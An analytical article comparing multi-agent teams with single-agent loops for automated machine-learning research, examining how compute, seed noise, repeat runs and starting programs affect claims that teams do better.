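# Comparing multi-agent and single-agent automated research systems at matched and extended compute

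## What is a research loop, and what does comparing one agent with a team involve?

An automated research system is software in which AI agents do the trial-and-error part of machine-learning research. An agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. The agent proposes a change to some code, runs an experiment to see whether the change helps, and keeps it if it does. One agent can do this alone, or several can work on the same problem and share what they learn. In 2026, several groups built teams of agents and reported that the teams beat a lone agent. It is harder to tell whether a team won because its members cooperated or because it used more compute.

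### The single-agent loop

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is the best-known single-agent research loop. It is built around three files. The agent may edit only train.py, which contains a small GPT-style language model and its training code. It may change anything in that file, including the network's architecture, its size and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training). Data preparation and scoring are in prepare.py, which the agent may not edit, so it cannot improve its score by changing how the scoring works. A human writes the third file, program.md, a page of plain-language instructions. Each training run lasts five minutes by the clock, excluding start-up and compilation, which allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

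The score is val_bpb, validation bits per byte. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On text held out from training, one adds up how surprised the model was by the tokens that actually came, and divides by the length of the text in bytes. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a later system with the same score, gives the formula:

$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_i \text{bytes}(x_i)}$$

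Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ after reading everything before it. If the model gave a four-byte token a probability of 1/16, the surprise is 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens matters because a model with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Its error per token would look worse even if it predicted the text equally well.

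The five-minute limit means that experiments compare how well networks learn in a fixed time, rather than in a fixed number of training steps. A larger network may learn more from each step but completes fewer of them, so a change that slows training helps only if the extra learning per step makes up for the lost steps. In an adaptation of *autoresearch* for Apple's chips, a four-layer network typically beats an eight-layer one for this reason. The ranking therefore applies only to five-minute runs on one kind of machine. Karpathy concedes that results from different hardware are not comparable, and the winner at five minutes might not win after an hour.

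In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe a similar loop, which they ran on an image-recognition network. The agent reads the log of past experiments, proposes one change with a written reason, edits the code, and submits the run. It then compares the result with that of the champion, the best program found so far. If the new program is better, it becomes the champion; otherwise, the agent reverts the change and starts again from the champion.

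The table illustrates this with invented numbers for Karpathy's task. The learning rate controls how much training adjusts the weights at each step.

| Experiment | Change to the champion | val_bpb | Decision | Champion's val_bpb afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.9980 | First champion | 0.9980 |
| 1 | Higher learning rate | 0.9941 | Keep | 0.9941 |
| 2 | Wider network | 0.9987 | Discard | 0.9941 |
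| 3 | Slower decay of the learning rate | 0.9936 | Keep | 0.9936 |
| 4 | Different initial weights | 0.9952 | Discard | 0.9936 |

The agent discarded the program from experiment 4, even though it was better than the one the search began with. The experiment added new initial weights to the two changes already accepted, and the result was worse than with those two changes alone, so the agent had two accepted improvements after four experiments.

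Plotting the last column against the number of experiments gives the best-so-far curve, which drops at each accepted improvement and stays flat in between. Two systems can be compared by their scores after the same number of experiments, or by how many experiments each needed to reach the same score. Once the curves have flattened, a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in the number of experiments.

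Gains do tend to flatten. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that keep-or-discard is greedy hill-climbing, which rejects a change that hurts now even if it would have led to a larger gain later. Over roughly a hundred experiments, one early idea supplied about 80% of their agent's total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and several dozen fruitless hypotheses followed before progress resumed. They stress that this was one run of one agent on one problem, but it shows why people hope teams will help. Several agents could continue to pursue several directions, where a lone agent follows one.

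According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. He expects every leading AI lab to adopt the method, and wants the next version to emulate a research community instead of a single PhD student.

Forecasts of how far AI can speed up AI research depend partly on whether cooperation helps agents make more progress with each experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, and they describe a field with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A lab can relieve that shortage by adding agents if cooperation makes each experiment more productive, but if teams win only by running more experiments, progress is limited by the supply of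 processors.

### Three ways to use several agents

The simplest arrangement is to run several copies of the single-agent loop side by side, each with its own champion and log, and keep the best result. This is called best-of-N, where N is the number of copies. The copies don't count as a team here because they never exchange anything.

In a sharing team, the agents see one another's results while they work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a team with no roles or assigned work, in which each agent has its own workspace and can post or read notes on a forum at any time. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) has a more elaborate design. Its agents share one champion, a log of every experiment including failures, and a forum where they criticise proposals before anyone uses processor time on them. By default, three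 "analysts" propose experiments and six other agents run them, grouped into smaller teams that the agents themselves form and reorganise. When one agent improves the champion, all the others build on the improvement.

In a managed team, one agent directs the others. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the manager assigns work and collects reports, and the workers don't communicate with each other. Karpathy tried both managed and independent work, according to *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, a second-hand blog post. Eight coding agents, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), worked either as solo researchers or as juniors under a "chief scientist". The post gives no scores for either arrangement.

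Actual systems often fall between these types. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its designs as a hierarchy under a central agent. But in each round, three workers devise changes independently, and the coordinator tries to merge changes only if more than one has beaten the champion. The workers also read a shared memory of earlier findings. The design is therefore part best-of-N, part sharing team and part managed team. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) attributes some of the confusion to labels such as "hierarchical", which don't distinguish who may send messages to whom from who decides which agent acts next. The same communication network can operate with one agent in control or with none.

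### Why a better score need not come from teamwork

Comparing scores by round alone can mean comparing systems that used quite different resources, as Shen and colleagues' experiment shows. They ran three systems for the same number of rounds, with the same training time for each candidate program. The single agent tests one candidate a round, while the coordinator's group can test four, one from each worker plus the merged version. After ten rounds, the single agent has tested ten candidates and the group up to forty. The third system is a team of three specialists who edit one shared program in a relay of six turns before training it. This team also normally tests one candidate a round, but it calls a language model six times to produce it, and the time budget doesn't include the time those calls take. Shen and colleagues also report the number of proposals, the failures and the cumulative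 training time.

Extra attempts help even when agents don't cooperate. In an example from Wang and colleagues, five independent runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, where higher is better. On average, one run picked at random scores 5.4 and the better of two scores 7.1, while the best of all five scores 9. These gains don't require any agent to become more capable or learn from another. A team of five that scored 8 would therefore beat the average single run but not the best of five independent runs.

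One of Karpathy's eight agents made the same kind of mistake in its own research. According to the blog post, it reported as a discovery that a wider network lowers the validation error. A bigger network trained for longer will usually do that when data is plentiful, and Karpathy had to explain that the result was spurious. The agent had credited a design choice for an improvement that came from additional compute. A researcher who gives a team more experiments and then credits teamwork for the better result makes the same mistake.

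Unequal spending can also obscure the difference between a team and a lone agent. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) includes a test in which each had twenty hours to speed up the same inference engine, the software that runs a trained language model, on identical pairs of Macs. At the deadline the team was ahead, with a speed-up of 1.083 times, but it had spent $509 and the lone agent $200. The two were close when the team had spent $200, after eight hours, so unequal spending accounts for much of the final gap. On another task, speeding up code for an AMD graphics chip, the team still led when each spent $300, making the code 2.13 times as fast, compared with 1.65 times for the lone agent.

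Akhbari argues that "multi-agent is better" is ambiguous unless we know which part of the system changed. A team and a single agent may differ in communication, starting information, memory and budget. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of cooperation is to keep the number of agents the same and remove the links between them. Gao and colleagues ran such a variant, with solo loops that could not see each other's results. Their main comparison with autoresearch matches experimental compute, the processor time used to train and score candidates, but not the tokens the agents use in thinking.

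### What "more compute" can mean

A claim that teams do better with more compute could refer to any of three purchases.

A lab can train each candidate for longer, as Shen and colleagues did when they ran their systems at 300 seconds a candidate and again at 600. Doubling the time doubles the compute per candidate without testing more ideas. It also changes the problem, since a large, slow network that loses at five minutes may win at ten. The val_bpb scores from the two settings cannot go on the same curve, because even the unmodified starting program would score differently after twice the training.

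Alternatively, the lab can keep the length of training the same and run more experiments in the same search. This extends the best-so-far curve to the right, and how much the extra experiments improve the result depends on how flat the curve has become.

Another way to extend compute is to add agents. Wang and colleagues measure their budgets this way, giving each agent twelve hours and using up to 100 agents. More agents do not necessarily run more experiments. A single GPU can complete at most twelve five-minute runs an hour, whether one agent proposes them or nine do, and while one agent uses the GPU, the others can only read, argue and wait. Gao and colleagues restricted their team to one GPU per task in their biomedical tests, so the experiments that needed the GPU ran one after another. With four GPUs on Karpathy's task, the time per experiment fell by a factor of only 2.18, because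 the agents' thinking took as long as before.

The number of agents in a system depends on how "agent" is defined. Akhbari counts a component as an agent only if it has a private memory that lasts from one turn to the next. Under this definition, a critic is an agent if it keeps its own notes between turns, but a tool if it starts afresh on each call.

The same amount of compute can produce different results depending on how it is used. On one machine-learning task scored out of 100, Wang and colleagues extended a single agent's run from six hours to twelve, and its average score rose from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared a forum and worked for six hours each, also twelve agent-hours in total, raised the average by 5.4 points.

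## How did the AutoScientists team and a single loop compare from the same start?

In the main comparison by Gao and colleagues, the AutoScientists team and Karpathy's single-agent loop started from the same program, used the same language model and ran fifty experiments each. The team finished ahead, with a val_bpb of 0.9777 against the single loop's 0.9790. However, repeat runs of the team scored both better and worse than the single loop, so this result is weaker evidence for teams than it first appears. The team's advantage was clearer on a protein-prediction problem, where each system ran three times and every team run beat every single-agent run.

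### How the team works

The team has nine agents, six experimenters and three analysts, and none of them is in charge. They share the forum, the champion and the log, as well as lists of dead ends and a queue of proposals for each group of agents. The system calls the agents in a fixed rotation. On its turn, an agent looks at a list of what has changed, opens only the files it needs, does one piece of work and saves its notes for next time.

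In the AutoScientists system that Gao and colleagues tested, an administrative agent acts once, at launch, and takes no part in the search. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a study that adapts both systems to searching telecom support tickets, instead describes AutoScientists as a central orchestrator that manages specialised sub-agents.

A run starts with a discussion because no agent belongs to a group yet. Each agent posts the research directions it considers promising, ranks them with reasons, comments on earlier posts and votes on whether to keep talking. Once a majority votes to stop, the participating analyst that comes last in alphabetical order writes down the groups and their members. The alphabetical rule is there only so that exactly one agent does this. In one run on Karpathy's task, twelve posts led to three groups, which worked on the network's architecture,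 the training schedule and throughput (how many training steps fit into five minutes).

The analysts then fill the queues. On each turn, an analyst searches the champion's code for numerical settings that no experiment has varied, and uses the log to rank research directions by how much past experiments in each one moved the score. Directions with fewer than three experiments get a bonus because there is little evidence about them yet. The analyst must make two proposals in different directions, and at least one must be bold. Changing the number of weights in the network by 10% or more counts as bold, and so does fixing a confirmed bug. An analyst with no bold idea must explain why on the forum. These rules make it harder to fill the queue with small adjustments to one setting.

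A bad proposal that other agents catch on the forum uses some tokens but no GPU time. An experiment agent then claims a proposal from its group's queue and tests it, and a lock stops a second agent from claiming the same one.

AutoScientists has a stricter acceptance test than Karpathy's loop, which keeps any program with a lower score. The same program gets slightly different scores when an agent trains it with different random seeds, so some apparent improvements are luck. Because all nine agents share a champion, one lucky score would mislead them all. AutoScientists therefore accepts a new program immediately only if the improvement is more than twice the measured seed noise. If the improvement is smaller, the agent trains the program again with another seed, and the program must beat the champion both times.

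Failed changes go on the list of dead ends. An analyst who proposes a value in a range that has already failed must state what is different this time. After a success, at least one of the analyst's next two proposals has to build on the reason it worked. One run's biggest improvement came from halving the batch, the amount of text the network processes between updates to its weights. This allowed about twice as many updates in the five minutes. Several later improvements, including removing a layer from the network, also worked by fitting in more updates.

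An analyst reopens the discussion when recent experiments have brought no improvement or the proposals have become too similar. The agents can then split or merge groups, close a group whose direction is no longer productive, and move members to another group.

### Fifty experiments from the same program

Both systems started with the unmodified training program from Karpathy's repository, which has a val_bpb of 0.998. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every experiment ran on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Fifty experiments take a little over four hours of training. Gao and colleagues plot the scores against the number of experiments rather than elapsed time, so that a system doesn't gain from having more GPUs. The AutoScientists team used more tokens than the single loop.

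The paper describes orchestration, the way a system organises its agents, as the only difference, but here that includes the analysts' rules and the acceptance test as well as the communication between agents. The acceptance test also affects the comparison of scores, because the single loop can keep a program due to one lucky seed, while the team has to confirm its small gains. The single loop's score is therefore more likely to overstate its program's quality, and the team's true lead could be slightly larger than the measured 0.0013.

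Even so, the team's lead is small compared with how much both systems improved. The team lowered val_bpb by 0.0203 from the starting score and the single loop by 0.0190, about 94% as much. Their best-so-far curves stayed within about 0.005 of each other for the first ten experiments, then the team moved ahead and stayed ahead for the rest of the comparison.

The similar start is unsurprising, because cooperation can't add much while a large improvement is still easy to find. Halving the batch size produced more than half of the total gain in the run described above. When Gao and colleagues had six agents work without seeing each other's results, five of them found this change within their first two experiments.

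The claim that the team is 1.9 times faster comes from counting the experiments each system needed to reach about 0.978. The team needed 34, while the single loop needed 65 and had to continue past the fifty-experiment budget to get there. At five minutes per experiment, the team used 170 minutes of training and the single loop used 325.

The same lead can be described as a difference of 0.0013 or as a near-halving of the GPU time. Both descriptions are accurate because the curves had almost flattened by then, which also makes the speed ratio depend heavily on the target. No ratio can be calculated for 0.9773, which the single loop eventually reached, because the team's run ended at 0.9777.

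Gao and colleagues attribute the faster progress to parallelism. Three groups of agents could pursue three directions at once, while the single loop had to take them one at a time. This would explain why the team needed fewer hours, but not why it needed fewer experiments, because three experiments run side by side still count as three. Parallel work could even raise the count, since none of the three can use the others' results. If the team did need fewer experiments, it must have chosen better ones, perhaps because of the criticism on the forum or the record of dead ends.

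### Repeat runs and the longer single-agent run

Gao and colleagues also ran the team three times from the beginning to see how much its results vary. The final scores were 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, averaging 0.9784. The team's score of 0.9777 in the main comparison equals the best of these, and the single loop's 0.9790 falls within their range.

The run in the main comparison is probably a fourth run rather than one of these three, though this isn't clear. It has the same final score as the first repeat, but the team accepted 11 changes in 71 experiments in the main run and 8 in 75 in the repeat. The agents also formed different groups.

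The repeats also ran for more than fifty experiments. The table shows each run's result at fifty experiments, as far as it can be inferred from the timing of its improvements, and its final result.

| Run | Best val_bpb after 50 experiments | Final val_bpb | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, main comparison | 0.9777 | 0.9777 | 71 |
| Team, repeat 1 | 0.9796 or higher | 0.9777 | 75 |
| Team, repeat 2 | 0.9795 or higher | 0.9795 | 64 |
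| Team, repeat 3 | About 0.978 | 0.9780 | 62 |
| Single loop | 0.9790 | 0.9773 | 83 |

After fifty experiments, two of the three repeats were behind the single loop. One of them, Repeat 1, overtook it only at experiment 54, when removing a layer lowered the score from 0.9796 to 0.9777. If Gao and colleagues had used either of these two repeats for their main comparison, the single loop would have come out ahead.

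The speed advantage was also smaller in the repeats. Repeat 1 reached 0.978 at experiment 54 and repeat 3 came close to it at around experiment 48, so they were roughly 1.2 and 1.4 times as fast as the single loop. Repeat 2 had not reached 0.978 when it stopped at experiment 64. Only one of the team runs in the table halved the single loop's GPU time.

Much of this variation comes from when a run happens to try a few very productive changes. Repeat 3 trailed the other two until experiment 37, then improved by 0.0048 at experiment 43 by widening the network. Repeat 2 ended before it tried the layer removal that helped repeat 1, and might have caught up with more time. Gao and colleagues find it reassuring that all three runs took different routes and still ended between 0.978 and 0.980. But the single loop passed through the same range, so the similar final scores may be due more to the training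 program than to the team.

The single loop also kept improving after the first fifty experiments, from 0.9790 to 0.9773 by the end of its 83 experiments, and accepted 15 changes in all. The team's main run reached 0.9777 by about experiment 45 and did not improve in the remaining 26. Gao and colleagues warn against treating the final values as a controlled comparison, because the runs have different lengths and the gap of 0.0004 is smaller than the seed noise.

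That is a good reason not to declare the single loop the winner. The longer curve still shows that the loop was not stuck at 0.9790. With more experiments, it reached a score that none of the team runs in the table improved on. In these runs, then, the case for the team rests on getting there sooner, and even that varies between runs. (The result was very different when both systems continued from the team's champion.)

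We also don't know how typical the single loop's run was, because there is only one. A second single-agent run might have been clearly better or worse. After 65 experiments, the single loop's score was about 0.978, roughly level with the average final score of the three repeats, which had run for between 62 and 75 experiments.

The starting score varied. In repeat 1, the agents recorded the original program at 0.9948 rather than 0.998. This difference is more than twice the team's lead after fifty experiments, and larger than seed noise would normally produce. Some of the apparent progress from 0.998 may therefore come from the machine or the set-up rather than the agents' changes. To rule this out, both systems would have to score the unmodified program on the same machine before they start.

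Changing the language model made about as much difference to the final score as changing from one agent to a team. Gao and colleagues ran the team once more with OpenAI's Codex in place of Claude Code. It reached 0.9765 by experiment 19 and did not improve in the rest of the 100-experiment run. That score is 0.0012 better than the main Claude run's, while the team and the single loop differed by 0.0013. Because this was one run of a different length, they conclude only that the team works comparably well with either model. The fast start is not evidence for teamwork, because there is no single loop with Codex to compare it with.

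### Protein fitness prediction

The protein experiment is a better test because Gao and colleagues repeated it for both the team and the single loop. The agents had to predict how mutations in the coronavirus spike protein affect its binding to ACE2, the human receptor through which the virus enters cells. The score is Spearman's correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the mutated proteins with the measured one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

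Both systems started from Kermut, an existing prediction method that scores 0.747 on this problem. They had the same experimental compute and the same number of experiments.

| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.8407 | 0.8389 | 0.8336 | 0.8377 ± 0.0037 |
| Single loop | 0.8051 | 0.8059 | 0.8155 | 0.8088 ± 0.0058 |

The worst team run beat the best single-agent run by 0.018, more than the spread within either group. The single loop still made about two-thirds of the team's average improvement over Kermut.

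The programs show where the difference came from. Kermut uses one "zero-shot" predictor, a model that estimates the effect of a mutation without any measurements from the experiment. Both the team and the single loop found that adding more of these predictors helps. The three team runs used fifteen, seven and seven of them.

All three team runs also reshaped the distribution of the binding values that the method learns to predict, and none of the single-agent runs found a change of this kind. The measured values are unevenly distributed, which makes them awkward for Kermut's statistical model. Two of the team runs replaced each value with one based on its rank or quantile.

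This one idea could account for most of the team's lead. When Gao and colleagues removed it from the best team program, the score fell from 0.8407 to 0.8070, close to the single loop's average of 0.8088. This result is more informative than a small difference in val_bpb because it identifies an idea that the team found three times out of three and the single loop never found. However, it doesn't establish which part of the team's design led to the discovery.

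Reshaping the measurements improves the ranking but makes predictions of the values themselves less accurate. The program's average squared error was 0.453, and would have been 0.350 without the reshaping. The agents were working towards a better ranking, so they had no reason to avoid the larger error. A biologist who needs to know how strongly a protein binds, and not just which one binds best, might prefer the version without reshaping.

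The agents may also have tailored their programs to this particular data, because the benchmark, ProteinGym, has no separate test set. Its official score comes from cross-validation, in which the method learns from part of the data and predicts the rest, and the agents could see this score as they worked. To check for this, Gao and colleagues applied the team's best program, unchanged, to all 217 protein datasets in the benchmark. Its average correlation was 0.700, compared with Kermut's 0.657, so the improvement extends well beyond the problem on which the team developed the program. They report no such test of a program from the single loop, so we don't know whether the team's advantage over the loop would also extend to the other datasets.

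### Twenty-four biomedical tasks

BioML-Bench is a broader comparison, with 24 prediction tasks in biology and medicine. It ranks each result against earlier entries on a leaderboard, so a percentile of 80 means that 80% of those entries scored lower. Gao and colleagues gave the team and the single loop the same processor time, which was four hours on one H100 for each task, or sixteen hours for medical imaging. The team's language-model bill was more than four times as high.

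| Type of task | Number of tasks | Single loop, mean percentile | Team, mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical imaging | 4 | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| Drug discovery | 9 | 46.2 | 64.5 |
| Single-cell biology | 5 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Protein engineering | 6 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| All tasks | 24 | 66.1 | 74.4 |

The overall means have standard errors of 7.4 points for the single loop and 6.2 for the team. These errors are large mainly because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Both systems scored at the 5th percentile on one imaging task and at the 100th on several others. Since both attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more useful.

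On that basis, the two systems tied on 14 of the 24 tasks. The team had a higher percentile on seven and the single loop on three. Nearly all of the 8.3-point difference in the means comes from three drug-discovery tasks, which involve predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, how easily it passes through a layer of intestinal cells, and whether it blocks hERG, a potassium channel. The team led by 50, 75 and 71 percentile points on these. On the other 21 tasks, its gains and losses almost cancelled out, and it led by an average of 0.2 points.

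Some of those large leads reflect small differences in prediction. On the blood-brain barrier task, the score is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen molecule that crosses the barrier above one that doesn't. The single loop scored 0.909, at the 25th percentile, and the team scored 0.920, at the 75th. The leaderboard scores there are close together, so a slightly better or worse run could change the ranking a lot.

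Gao and colleagues ran most of the tasks only once, but they ran the hERG task three times, and the team scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862. The benchmark average includes only the first and best of these runs, which ranked at the 86th percentile. Another research agent scored 0.832 on the task and ranked at the 43rd percentile, so the team's weakest run could not have ranked higher than that. Using the weakest run instead would have lowered the team's mean percentile over all 24 tasks by at least 1.8 points. All three runs beat the single loop's only attempt, which scored 0.800, so the team's advantage on this task may well be real, though its size is uncertain.

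Two systems can also have the same percentile when one scores higher. The benchmark includes the same spike-protein problem as before, but here the agents had to write a program from scratch instead of improving Kermut. The team's three runs scored 0.670, 0.635 and 0.685, and the single loop's one run scored 0.593, yet both systems are at the 82nd percentile in the benchmark table. The unmodified Kermut program scored 0.747, higher than any of these runs, so a good starting program helped more than a team on this problem.

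On raw scores alone, the team did better on 15 tasks and the single loop on nine. For example, the single loop was better at predicting how quickly the liver clears a drug. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.733 with the measurements, compared with 0.691 for the team's.

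## Did the team's lead grow when both continued from its best model?

Gao and colleagues also had both systems try to improve the team's best program, which had a val_bpb of 0.9777. The team lowered the score to 0.9730 in 93 experiments, while the single loop ran 100 experiments and never beat the starting program. Gao and colleagues conclude that the team's advantage grows with the number of experiments. The result is good evidence that the team was better at improving this program. It is weaker evidence about long runs in general, because the team had built the program and there was no matching test that started both systems from the single loop's best program.

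### Seven accepted changes against none

Both systems started from the program that was the team's best after fifty experiments in the first comparison. They also received EXPLORED.md, which listed the directions that had already failed. Gao and colleagues report that the team then made seven accepted improvements.

| Accepted change | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Order of query-key normalisation | When the network rescales the vectors it uses to decide which earlier tokens matter |
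| Matrix initialisation | The values in the weight matrices before training starts |
| Width of the value-embedding gate | The size of a small component that controls how much of an extra vector for each token enters the calculation |
| Final learning-rate fraction | How far the learning rate has fallen by the end of training |
| Softcap value | A limit on how large the network's raw scores for the next token can grow |
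| Compile autotuning | How the software chooses fast GPU code for the network |
| Noise-floor recalibration | The recorded score of the starting champion, not the program |

The last entry is a new measurement of the program the team already had, so the team made only six improvements. The system's records seem to routinely count such measurements as accepted changes. In repeat 1 of the first comparison, the eight accepted changes included the initial scoring of the original program. Gao and colleagues don't state how much the recalibration changed the champion's score. If it lowered the score, part of the 0.0047 gain is a correction rather than progress. If it raised the score, the six real changes achieved more than 0.0047.

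Karpathy's task doesn't count compilation toward the five-minute limit, so the autotuning change lets the software spend extra time looking for faster code without using up training time. The change would be worth less to someone who had to pay for the whole run, including compilation.

The team's gain is too large for seed noise to explain. When Gao and colleagues retrained programs with different seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.0007, and the gain is almost seven times that.

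The single loop kept none of its 100 attempts, even though it accepts any program with a lower score. Its best attempt scored 0.9783, only 0.0006 worse than the champion's 0.9777. This is surprising because, if the changes had made no difference, seed noise alone should have put about half of the attempts below the champion's usual score. Either nearly all of the changes made the program worse, or 0.9777 was a better score than the champion would normally get on the single loop's machine.

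The second possibility is worth checking because the original program's score differed by 0.0032 between runs. If the single loop's machine scored programs too high by that much, the loop would have rejected every smaller improvement. The team re-scored the champion and could correct for such a difference, but the single loop's record contains no accepted recalibration. Correcting an error of 0.0032 would still not close the gap, because the loop's best attempt would then be 0.9751, which is better than the champion but well short of the team's 0.9730.

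### The argument that the lead grows

The team led by 0.0013 after fifty experiments from the original program. Both systems then restarted from the team's best model, at 0.9777, which reset the lead to zero. The lead reached 0.0047 in 93 experiments, growing about twice as fast per experiment as before. Gao and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the single loop runs out of changes that help while the team continues to find them.

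The team also slowed down, gaining 0.0203 in its first fifty experiments and 0.0047 in the next 93, or about an eighth as much per experiment. The lead grew faster only because the single loop had stopped improving.

An earlier version of the paper said the advantage "grows with compute". The current version says it grows "with the number of experiments", which is better because neither system trained its candidates for longer or added agents.

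The proposals are the main evidence for saturation. In 100 attempts, the single loop never proposed the team's first successful change, which was to the order of query-key normalisation. It instead kept adjusting settings that the team had already tuned. In repeat 1, which ended at the same score of 0.9777, the agents tried a narrower and a wider version of one part of each layer, and four other lengths for the final decay of the learning rate, but all six changes made the model worse.

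Lone agents have gotten stuck like this in other experiments too. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had coding agents train a small GPT to a target error in as few steps as possible, and found that OpenAI's Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few training settings.

Gao and colleagues take the missing proposal as a sign that the team gained from considering more kinds of hypothesis, not just from more compute. They are right about experimental compute, since the single loop ran seven more experiments than the team. But the missing proposal doesn't rule out an effect of inference compute, because a system that uses more tokens to think may come up with more varied ideas for that reason alone.

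The analysts' checklist, which a lone agent could follow, could also explain part of the difference. At least three of the six real changes (the gate width, the final learning-rate fraction and the softcap) alter numbers in the code, which the analysts' rules require them to check.

The evidence about proposals covers only the first of the six changes. It would help to know whether the single loop proposed any of the other five, and whether it tried anything promising that the team missed.

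### Hidden differences behind a matched start

The design rules out some simple explanations. The team did not begin with a better program or run more experiments, and because the file was shared, the single loop didn't have to rediscover the team's failures. The remaining doubts are mostly about where the program and the file came from.

A program's score doesn't show which improvements are still available. A lone agent might usually start by tuning the batch size, learning rates and network size. If the team had already tuned these in its best program, the agent's usual ideas would no longer work. The analysts' checklist would still lead them to untouched settings, so the team would have more left to try on the same program.

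The single loop's own run suggests that something like this happened, because there it kept improving until it reached 0.9773. So 0.9777 is where the loop stopped finding improvements to this program, not a general limit on what it can reach.

Starting from a different team champion might also have changed the result. For example, a single loop that started from repeat 2's champion could still have tried the layer removal that helped repeat 1.

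However, the origin of the program could also have helped the single loop, though I would not give this much weight. The team had already put fifty experiments into the program, and a newcomer might notice what the team had overlooked. The team had also stopped making progress, finding nothing more in the last 26 experiments of its main run. The single loop still found nothing, but both systems used the same language model and probably tend to overlook the same things.

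Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *FORK-AND-FLUSH* on what happens when an agent takes over existing work. They mapped the programs that agents wrote during long runs and found that each run tended to stay with one family of approaches, which they call an idea basin. Periodically erasing the agent's conversation history while keeping its files raised the average score across eleven tasks from 0.45 to 0.55 for the same budget, on a scale from 0 (worst result) to 1 (best). So part of what keeps an agent stuck is its memory of its own reasoning rather than the program.

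This is slight evidence for saturation. Gao and colleagues started their runs in new sessions, so the single loop had the team's program without the history of building it, and should have been freer to try something different. But Cai and colleagues studied agents that returned to their own files, not agents that took over another system's.

The file of dead ends has a similar problem, because a change that fails on one champion may succeed on a later one. In repeat 1, cutting the original network from eight layers to six was one of the worst failures, raising the score by 0.0278, because it removed almost half of the network's weights. After the agents had widened the network, cutting it from eight layers to seven was the last accepted improvement. The agents in repeat 1 also rejected two softcap values while they were still working on the original program, but the team later accepted a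 new softcap value. Repeat 1 may not be the run that produced the shared champion, but any list of failures from a long search will contain outdated entries.

An agent that treats such a list as prohibitions will avoid directions that are worth another look. The team's rule for reopening failed ranges guards against this, but the single loop doesn't get that rule just by being given the same file.

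The file also doesn't record which ideas the team knew it hadn't tried. At the end of repeat 1, the agents listed most kinds of weight initialisation as untested, and matrix initialisation later became one of the accepted changes. A new AutoScientists run normally starts with an empty log, so the team may not have had this list when it continued from the champion. Gao and colleagues don't say whether the agents kept their earlier notes.

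Finally, each system ran only once from this start, so the count of six improvements to none is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the single loop's 100 experiments had the team's success rate of 6 in 93, the probability that all of them would fail would be about 1 in 800. But this calculation treats the experiments as independent, and they aren't, because an agent that keeps returning to the same settings can fail many times for the same reason.

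Runs of the same agent can differ greatly. Cai and colleagues ran one agent eight times from the same start on a problem adapted from a programming contest. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computing. Prime Intellect found so much variation in its benchmark that it launched most runs at least three times. So a second single loop might have tried the query-key change in its first ten experiments.

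### Starting each system from both champions

A crossed design, in which each system continues from its own best program and from the other's, would show how much of the result depends on which system built the starting program. Gao and colleagues have results for two of the four combinations and a partial result for a third.

| Starting program | Team continues | Single loop continues |
|---|---|---|
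| Team's champion | Gained 0.0047 in 93 experiments | Gained nothing in 100 experiments |
| Single loop's champion | Not run | Gained 0.0017 in 33 experiments, as part of its original run |

The useful quantity is the team's gain minus the single loop's gain from the same start. Call this difference $D_T$ when both start from the team's champion and $D_L$ when both start from the single loop's. Then

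$$S = \frac{D_T + D_L}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{D_T - D_L}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the team's advantage averaged across the two starts, and $H$ is the home advantage, the extra benefit of working from one's own champion. Adding the two equations gives $D_T = S + H$, where $D_T$ is the published difference of 0.0047. No analysis of that one comparison can separate $S$ from $H$.

If the team also led by 0.0047 when both continued from the single loop's best model, $S$ would be 0.0047 and $H$ would be zero. If the single loop led by 0.0047 instead, $S$ would be zero and home advantage, $H$, would account for the whole published difference. If they tied, $S$ and $H$ would each be 0.00235.

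Suppose first that repeat runs confirm the two results from the team's champion. There are then four possibilities for the single loop's champion:

- **The team improves it and the single loop doesn't.** The team can make progress from either start after the single loop has stopped. This would be the best support for the saturation argument.
- **The single loop improves it and the team doesn't.** Each system can improve only the kind of program it builds. The published result would then be about the starting program, and would give no reason to expect a team to pull ahead in a long run.
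- **Both improve it.** The single loop's champion still has improvements that are easy enough for either system. If the team gains much more, it has a general advantage. If the gains are similar, the team may be better only on programs with no easy improvements left, or the team's champion may simply suit it. To decide between these, both systems could continue until the single loop stalls, and the team could then take over the stalled program.
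- **Neither improves it.** The team's success depended on something about its own champion, since it does no better than the single loop on another well-tuned program.

Repeat runs might also overturn the results from the team's champion. The single loop's 100 failures to improve that program may have been an unusually bad run, or the team's six changes to it an unusually good one. Each system might even do better with the other's champion, which would make $H$ negative. In that case, a lab should pass programs back and forth between the two systems rather than choose one.

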